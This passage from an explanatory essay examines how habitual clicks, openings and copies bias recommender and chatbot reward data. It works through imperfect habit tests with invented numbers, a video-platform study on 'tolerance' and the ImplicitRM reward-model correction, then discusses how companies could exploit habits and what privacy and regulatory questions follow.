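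The company could ask a sample of users whether they were glad to have seen a post, train a second model to predict their answers, and use that model in the ranking. It should not ask them whether they acted out of habit, because people can underestimate habit's influence. Wood and colleagues describe a study in which coffee drinkers said how much tiredness and habit drove their coffee drinking, then reported their current tiredness, surroundings and coffee drinking eight times a day for a week. In the reports, habit and tiredness had similar effects on coffee drinking, but participants had said tiredness mattered far more, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

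Ludwig and colleagues tentatively suggest testing whether a choice reflects careful thought by giving a small random sample of users extra information or a different description of the options. A considered choice should change less. This test could fail badly with habits, because someone who taps without reading will also make the same choice however the company describes the options. The company would first have to make sure that users had taken in the new information.

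### When the test is wrong

So far the company has known which of Karl's likes were habitual. In practice it would rely on an imperfect test. Suppose 30% of 1,000 openings of the transit app are habitual, and the test catches 70% of these but also flags 20% of the others. (These numbers and the ones below are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual openings | 210 | 90 | 300 |
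| Other openings | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The test flags 35% of openings as habitual, and two in five of those flags are wrong. If the company drops every flagged opening, the habitual share of its data falls from 30% to 14%, but it also loses a fifth of the openings that weren't habitual.

More of the same test's flags are wrong where habits are rarer. If only 10% of openings were habitual, it would flag 70 habitual openings and 180 others, so 72% of its flags would be wrong. A company could easily run into this problem if it developed its test on long-standing users and then applied it to new ones, who have had less time to form habits.

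The people a test for regular timing wrongly flags will mostly be those with good reasons to be regular. Suppose 200 of the 700 non-habitual openings come from commuters like Ines, who check the same train every morning, and 500 come from people who travel at varying times. The test flags 120 of the commuters' openings and 20 of the others', which makes up the 140. Dropping the flagged openings cuts the commuters' share of the non-habitual openings from 29% (200 of 700) to 14% (80 of 560). If the company then uses the data to choose between better delay alerts and a better map for occasional travelers, the commuters count half as much as they should.

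People may want some of the openings that are correctly flagged as habitual. Suppose they want half of their habitual openings, as Karl would if he went back to taking the train, and all of their other openings. Of the 350 flagged openings, 210 are habitual and 140 are not, so people want 105 of the habitual ones and all 140 of the others. If the company dropped all 350, it would remove 245 wanted openings along with 105 unwanted ones.

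Psychologists face the same problem in the laboratory. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues write that a valid test must be sensitive enough and must change the outcomes that might control the behavior. A test based on timing meets neither condition, because it doesn't change any outcome.

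*Bad habits–good goals?*, a meta-analysis of research on alcoholism, places each response on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control, which is a reason to use graded weights instead of a yes-or-no flag. Lowering an opening's weight also does less damage than deleting it when the test is wrong. But weighting doesn't correct a biased test. Halving the weight of every flagged opening would still make the commuters count for less than they should.

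### Hesitation and tolerance

No published live test appears to have changed a recommender's training based on whether users acted out of habit. The nearest evidence is in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, where Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed how a Chinese video platform treated clicks on videos that people didn't watch for long. They call it "hesitation" when a user is unsure whether a recommended item is interesting, and "tolerance" when a user spends time on an item that turns out to be unwanted.

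In two surveys, mostly of software developers, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation, and 59% said they felt frustrated, annoyed or that they had wasted their time after spending a lot of time on something and finding it uninteresting. Zou and colleagues then defined tolerance on the platform as clicking on a video and watching a smaller share of it than the user's own average. The platform had been counting every click as a positive example. The team counted tolerated videos as negatives in two test groups and as weak positives in two others. The weak positives had a weight between 0 and 1 that shrank the further viewing fell below the user's average.

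Each group had 80,000 users and was tested for seven days alongside a control group of similar size. Retention here means the share of one day's users who come back the next day.

| Group | Tolerated videos counted as | Average change in next-day retention | Average change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negatives | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Negatives | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak positives | +0.15% | +0.03% |
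| 4 | Weak positives | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Retention rose on 21 of the 28 test days, but the change varied widely, from −1.82% to +2.70% within the third group alone. With this much variation, seven days are too few to establish a gain in any single group, though the four groups together make a small gain likely. The study also didn't compare its method with a ranker that only predicts viewing time, so some of the benefit may have come simply from using information beyond clicks.

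Tolerance is different from habit. Everyone watches some videos for less than their own average, so even a perfect feed would produce "tolerated" videos. So would someone who finds the answer halfway through a repair video and leaves. If Karl habitually lets every video play to the end, few will fall far below his average, and the system will treat most of his viewing as interest.

Higher retention with slightly less viewing is consistent with people wasting less time. But Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people can also come back out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. A feed with fewer disappointing videos might strengthen a midnight routine that Karl would like to give up, and his return the next night would count as a success. The team didn't measure satisfaction or regret. Asking a random sample of users in the test and control groups whether they were glad of the time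 they had spent would have given much better evidence of whether they got what they wanted.

### Correcting a chatbot's reward model

Chatbot developers have a related problem with missing reactions, such as the good replies without hearts that Meta's reward model counted as 0. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction called ImplicitRM. Their main example is copying, and they assume that

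copied = liked × inclined to act

where each term is 1 or 0. A user copies a reply only if they like it and are inclined to act on it. People may often copy a good factual answer into a document, for example, but rarely copy a good line from a casual chat.

This creates two difficulties. A reply that nobody copied may still be a good one, so the data contain no definite negatives. The chance that an uncopied reply is good also differs from one kind of conversation to another, which is a form of selection bias. ImplicitRM trains one predictor for liking and another for the inclination to act, and uses both to estimate how likely it is that the user liked each uncopied reply. Suppose the predictors give a casual reply an 80% chance of being liked and a 25% chance that the user is inclined to act. The chance of a copy is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If the user doesn't copy it, the chance that they liked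 it anyway is

0.8 × 0.75 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75

so the method counts the reply as three-quarters positive instead of as a failure. It then updates both predictors and repeats the calculation.

To test this, Wang and colleagues took three public datasets of rated replies and simulated which good replies users would have copied. On one dataset, a reward model that treated every uncopied reply as bad explained 15% of the variation in the true preferences, while ImplicitRM explained 52%. ImplicitRM also explained the most variation on the other two. Chatbots trained with it scored better on three safety benchmarks. But the copying was simulated, and the simulated users never copied a reply they disliked.

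The team proves that the correction is unbiased if its estimates of liking and inclination are right. Copying rates alone can't guarantee that they are, because a reply with an 80% chance of being liked and a 25% inclination to act gets copied as often as one with the two numbers swapped. Telling the two replies apart requires other information.

ImplicitRM does not correct for habitual reactions, because it treats every copy as proof that the user liked the reply. It can handle a user who has a habit of never reacting, since that person simply has a low inclination to act. It can't handle one who copies everything. Suppose Karl copies 30% of replies automatically, good or bad. He likes only 20% of replies of a certain kind, and when he isn't copying automatically he copies a quarter of those he likes. He then copies

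0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.335

of these replies. The ones he both likes and copies make up 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.095 of the total. So he likes only 28% of what he copies, and ImplicitRM would count all of it as liked. The error could also spread, because his automatic copies would make similar uncopied replies look better too.

Wang and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, giving accidental clicks as an example. Accidental clicks are probably scattered across many kinds of replies, but habitual reactions recur with the same cue, like the hearts that Meta's users gave when saying goodbye. A term for habit would be easy to add to the model, but estimating it would require evidence from outside the log, such as asking people about some of the replies they had copied.

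### Cultivating habits

A company can use the same score to discount Karl's midnight openings and to identify when he is easiest to bring back. It could send him an alert at 11:55 p.m., or keep his icons in place while it moves everyone else's. If stopping takes effort, as Eder and Dignath suggest, the company could also make stopping slightly harder, for instance by removing the last page of a feed. Tiredness strengthens habits, so late evening would be an effective time for these tactics.

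A company that sells advertising has reason to prefer this use. Zou and colleagues' platform lost a little viewing time in three of four groups but gained returning users, a result such a company could easily accept. If it stopped encouraging unwanted habits, it might lose both viewing time and returning users.

Regulators could ban particular practices, such as midnight alerts, but companies can find others. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of US rules that made credit card companies disclose the monthly payment that would clear a balance in three years. The rules hardly changed what people paid, perhaps because the figure appeared on the statement and not where people were paying. Ludwig and colleagues propose giving people their own algorithms, which can adapt as fast as companies do. An assistant on Karl's phone might hold back alerts around midnight if he had said he wanted to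 sleep. But the assistant would need to serve Karl's interests, and one from a company that also sells advertising might not.

A promise to use habit scores only for discounting would not be enough, because a ranker that predicts taps from the time of day can learn to send alerts at habitual hours without receiving a habit score. An outside auditor could check for this by comparing how many alerts go to volunteers with strong unwanted habits and to similar volunteers without them.

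Detecting habits also requires sensitive data. A company would want to know when and where people open an app, what they did just before, how quickly they tapped and what they say they want. Karl's midnight record shows when he goes to bed and how often he stays up later than he meant to. Zou and colleagues recommend that platforms log more behavior, including fast-forwarding, changes of playback speed and lingering on a page, though 56% of respondents in their own survey had privacy concerns. Zou and colleagues also warn that inferring negative emotions from behavior risks overinterpreting it, and that such models should not be used to exploit users.

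A company could avoid labeling individuals by running its tests only on volunteers. It might find that people regret 60% of the visits they make after midnight without an alert, and give all such visits less weight in training. It wouldn't need a habit score for Karl, but it would also discount the half hour that Ines has set aside for herself. She could correct this if the app had a setting for visits she wants to keep. But many people never change a default, so the company should also ask some of the people whose visits it discounts whether it was wrong about them.
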